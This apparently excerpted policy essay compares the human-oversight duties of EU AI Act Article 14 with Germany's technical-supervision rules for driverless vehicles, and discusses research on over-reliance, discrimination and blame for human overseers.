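Users of Claude Code decide how closely to supervise it and can switch off nearly every permission prompt. The law sets a minimum level of supervision for some other autonomous systems. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act lists what a "high-risk" system must enable its human overseers to do. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a human supervisor for driverless vehicles, and also specifies what the vehicle must do when that person is silent, unreachable or wrong.

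### A recruiter under Article 14

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in certain products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job and uses a program to rank them, and a recruiter then invites the top 20 applicants. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the program's provider must enable the recruiter to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

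| Ability | What it means for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Knows that the program handles career breaks badly |
| Monitor it and notice faults | Sees that it has ranked every applicant from one university last |
| Remain aware of over-reliance | Remembers that a high rank can make an ordinary application look better |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or only a place in the ranking |
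| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Invites the applicant in 150th place |
| Intervene or stop the system | Halts the program with a stop button or something similar, and it comes to rest in a safe state |

The company that uses the program, called the deployer, has to choose a suitable overseer. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseer's competence, training, authority and support. A trainee who is not allowed to contradict the ranking would not qualify.

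The recruiter could have all these abilities and still correct very little. At three minutes per application, reading all 400 takes 20 hours, while reading the top 20 takes one. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 can invite the applicant ranked 150th but never learns that this person is worth inviting. Reading a random 40 of the other 380 would take two more hours. If the program had ranked 19 strong applicants below the top 20, that sample would include at least one of them almost 90% of the time. Article 14 does not specifically require such a sample.

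The wording on over-reliance is also weak, because the overseer only has to be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. The physicians in Pakistan had training in AI and still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output.

Article 14 allows the program either to hold all invitations and rejections until the recruiter approves them (a human in the loop) or to send them at midnight unless the recruiter objects (a human on the loop). The EU's data protection law restricts the second arrangement, because it limits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and regulators do not accept a token human role as real involvement.

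### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a system compares 50,000 faces with a watch list and produces 50 false matches. If a reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, 10 innocent people are affected. If two reviewers must agree and make their mistakes independently, the number falls to 2. The rule also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer confirms 90% of them, both confirm only 81%. That is a reasonable trade-off when a mistake could lead to an arrest, though two reviewers of the same picture, like two Waymo agents, would not be fully independent.

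The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

### Dates and missing standards

Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The EU postponed it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which gives the recruiter's employer another year, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

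The delay came partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025. These standards are important because Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but sets no minimum catch rate, maximum workload or time limit. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written guidance on the article, the *Human Oversight Guideline*, based on the 2024 text.

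The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission will instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the rules on machinery by 2 August 2028. This change will probably affect many industrial robot arms.

The Act similarly leaves motor vehicles to their own approval rules, and the Commission is to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules. A driverless car in Germany is therefore subject mainly to traffic and vehicle law. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, describes the Act as classing automated driving systems as high-risk and imposing strict duties on their manufacturers, which is misleading with regard to Article 14.

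### A shuttle bus under German law

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in areas that the authorities have approved. The Library of Congress (2021) notes that the lawmakers had shuttle buses and goods transport in mind. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres.

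The supervisor does not replace the driver and does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, according to *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024). The vehicle must alert the supervisor when it needs a decision. Remote driving is a separate activity with its own regulation from 2025.

Suppose a lorry is unloading in front of a driverless shuttle, and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid white line. Under the law, it must be able to do the following:

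1. The shuttle stops in as safe a place as possible and switches on its hazard lights. The law calls this a minimal-risk state.
2. It suggests a manoeuvre to the supervisor, here passing on the left, and sends data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre or leaves the shuttle where it is.
4. The shuttle checks the approved manoeuvre. If it would endanger people, the shuttle must refuse and remain in a minimal-risk state.
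5. Otherwise, the shuttle steers itself around the lorry.

If the supervisor has fallen asleep, the shuttle stays behind the lorry. It must also stop safely by itself if it reaches the limits of its abilities or its approved area, if a fault impairs its driving, or if it loses the radio connection. Both the supervisor and the passengers can deactivate it, and it must then stop safely. The supervisor also has to contact the passengers when the shuttle makes such a stop. JD Supra's *German Federal Council Clears the Way* lists this task alongside the other two.

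The law requires the vehicle to leave "sufficient" time when it announces that a decision is needed, but does not define how long that is. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over a vehicle. At 50 km/h, a shuttle covers 375 metres in that time. The shuttle has to be able to stop without help, so its safety does not depend on the supervisor responding any faster.

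### Engineers, helpers and safe stops

Germany sets high entry requirements for the job. Under the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), the regulation on operating these vehicles, the supervisor needs:

- a degree or state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training on the vehicle from its manufacturer
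- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
- a record that shows reliability, with no more than three penalty points

The supervisor may use helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must retrain them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Helpers who approve manoeuvres need a driving licence.

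Requiring the supervisor to have an engineering degree seems to make more sense for what follows a safe stop than for deciding whether a shuttle may cross a white line. Before letting the vehicle continue, the supervisor must investigate what caused the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect caused it, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until someone fixes the defect.

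In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the industry association Bitkom asks lawmakers to let a company act as the technical supervision, not only an individual. The amendment that the Deutscher Bundestag adopted in March 2026, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, did not make this change.

### Where the two designs differ

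| Situation | Article 14 | German Road Traffic Act |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders a stop | The system halts in a safe state | The vehicle brings itself to a safe stop |
| The human is silent | The designer decides | The vehicle drives on if it can do so within the rules and its limits, and otherwise stops |
| The human approves something dangerous | The designer decides | The vehicle must refuse if people would be in danger |
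| The connection fails | The designer decides | The vehicle stops safely |

Article 15 of the AI Act mentions fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but it does not prescribe a particular fallback. This is understandable, because the Act covers both hiring software and medical devices, and no single fallback would be safe for every product. A vehicle can usually stop, but a ventilator that did so could kill the patient.

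The German design is better for a machine that moves among people because it gives the vehicle something to do when the supervisor fails. But its safeguards depend on what the vehicle can recognise, and Uber's software in Tempe recognised the danger too late. Meeting a legal requirement that a vehicle recognise its own limits takes good engineering and testing.

The duty to refuse dangerous manoeuvres has the same weakness. In the Austin incident, a German vehicle that checked only for people in its lane might also have driven past the school bus.

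Safe stops can also cause traffic jams like the one in San Francisco. Suppose a power cut stops 829 German vehicles, and each of 70 supervisors needs five minutes to investigate a vehicle. The last vehicle would wait almost an hour. If a stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the regulation requires that it be removed from the road immediately and investigated afterwards. Meeting that requirement during such a power cut would take hundreds of recovery crews, or vehicles that stop where they don't endanger traffic. The owner must prove that a supervisor can deactivate the vehicles and approve manoeuvres at all times, but the section on supervisors doesn't limit the number of vehicles per supervisor.

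There is little evidence of how well the German system works. The licensing authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for this level of automation on 27 April 2026. Companies were still running tests, for which the regulation requires permanent monitoring by a technical supervisor on the spot. That job is much like the one in Tempe and has the same problems of attention. The Volkswagen subsidiary Moia began carrying selected passengers in Hamburg in July 2026, with a safety driver in each vehicle, according to *Moia startet in Hamburg Testbetrieb mit Fahrgästen* (2026). In August, Waymo announced that it would start in Munich with staff at the wheel and seek approval for driverless service later, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Waymo testet fahrerlose Taxis in München* (2026).

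### Green's argument against oversight rules

A fallback matters more if people cannot reliably do what the law expects of them, as Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concludes that there is little evidence people can do what these policies assume they can.

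Green also argues that such rules can do harm. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can point to the human who checks it, which reassures the public even though the human catches few errors. The rule then legitimises a system that the agency should have fixed or rejected, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the damage.

He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the system. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that Article 14 relies on human oversight without evidence that it works.

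Supporters of the AI Act can reply that it combines oversight with requirements for data, accuracy and risk management. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that persist despite those requirements. This answers part of Green's objection, since a provider cannot lawfully sell a badly flawed system just because a human will check it, but it does not show that the human will catch the remaining problems.

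### Experiments on people who oversee AI decisions

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in hiring and lending, two of the uses listed in Annex III. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with AI recommendations. Some received them from a program that discriminated, others from one designed to be fair.

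The professionals followed the fair program and the discriminatory one equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair program, although their own prejudices still affected them. For this task, correcting the program helped more than having a person check it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger influence in *No Thoughts Just AI*, where 528 people screened job applications with simulated AI advice. With no AI advice or unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they also favoured it in up to 90% of cases.

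Two other studies are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined real decisions at a child-abuse hotline in the United States, where a technical fault had made a program show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a superior's approval.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. In the third, 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. The third experiment took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits,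 which may have made the civil servants more alert.

The information available to the overseers probably explains some of the difference. Hotline staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with earlier records. A recruiter has much less evidence to use, because discrimination is hard to recognise in a single decision.

Suppose a program chooses between equally qualified men and women and recommends the man 60% of the time. A recruiter who sees 10 of these recommendations will on average see 6 men, but a fair program would recommend 6 or more men 38% of the time by chance. Over 1,000 recommendations, a fair program would recommend about 500 men, give or take 16, so 600 would be clear evidence of bias. An auditor with all the records can therefore easily find a bias that the recruiter may never have reason to suspect.

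These results support Green's proposal for institutional oversight in cases of discrimination, but not removing the individual overseer everywhere. A person with independent information about a case can catch an error before it does harm, as the hotline staff seem to have done, while an auditor would find it only afterward.

### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who misses an error may also be blamed for it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. People hold the nearest human responsible even though that person had limited control over what the system did.

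Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the automation and the information it gave them. In a review of 12 articles on oversight, Saghafian and colleagues similarly warn that operators remain responsible for the consequences even as their involvement and understanding decrease.

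The Tempe operator's conviction only partly fits this description, because she had working brakes and probably enough time to use them. Elish's concept applies most clearly to someone who could not have prevented the harm, and less well to someone who could have but whose employer had given them a job that people do badly.

German law reduces the supervisor's financial risk. The vehicle's owner is liable for damage regardless of fault, and the victim can claim directly from the owner's insurer. An ordinary driver has to disprove fault after a crash, but a technical supervisor is liable only under general law, for a culpable breach of their duties. These rules concern compensation, so a prosecutor could still charge a supervisor whose negligence killed someone.

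Article 14 does not put duties on the individual overseer either. The provider must make oversight possible, and the deployer must supply competent people with real authority. Giving a recruiter no time to read applications would count against the company. Bitkom's proposal could also move responsibility from the individual to the company, though lawmakers would then have to ensure that a qualified person still responded to calls from vehicles.

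### What an overseer needs

The most useful reply to Green and Elish is to specify when oversight can work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues say that an effective overseer must have enough power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. The recruiter has power through the override and the stop button, and knowledge from understanding the program's limits and output. Self-control is covered only indirectly, in the warning about over-reliance. A recruiter at the end of a ten-hour day may have every tool the law requires and still approve whatever is on the screen.

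Good intentions are harder to legislate for. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Their answers also suggested a need for guidance on when to override the AI. More knowledge alone would not change the decisions of a recruiter who sees the bias but expects the employer to prefer speed. The deployer's duty to provide authority and support could help, if it includes protecting people who reject the AI's advice.

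The German rules address self-control better because a supervisor who does not have to watch constantly can't cause a crash just by looking away, provided the vehicle handles the danger itself. The yearly test with simulated breakdowns also checks whether helpers can do the job, not just whether they have attended a course.

Standards for Article 14 could require something similar for the recruiter. A deployer could plant errors in the rankings, as Nolla could for its reviewers. If the recruiter missed most of them, the deployer would have to change the task or the program before it could reasonably call the oversight effective. This would meet part of Green's demand for evidence without changing the law, since Article 14 already contains the word "effectively".
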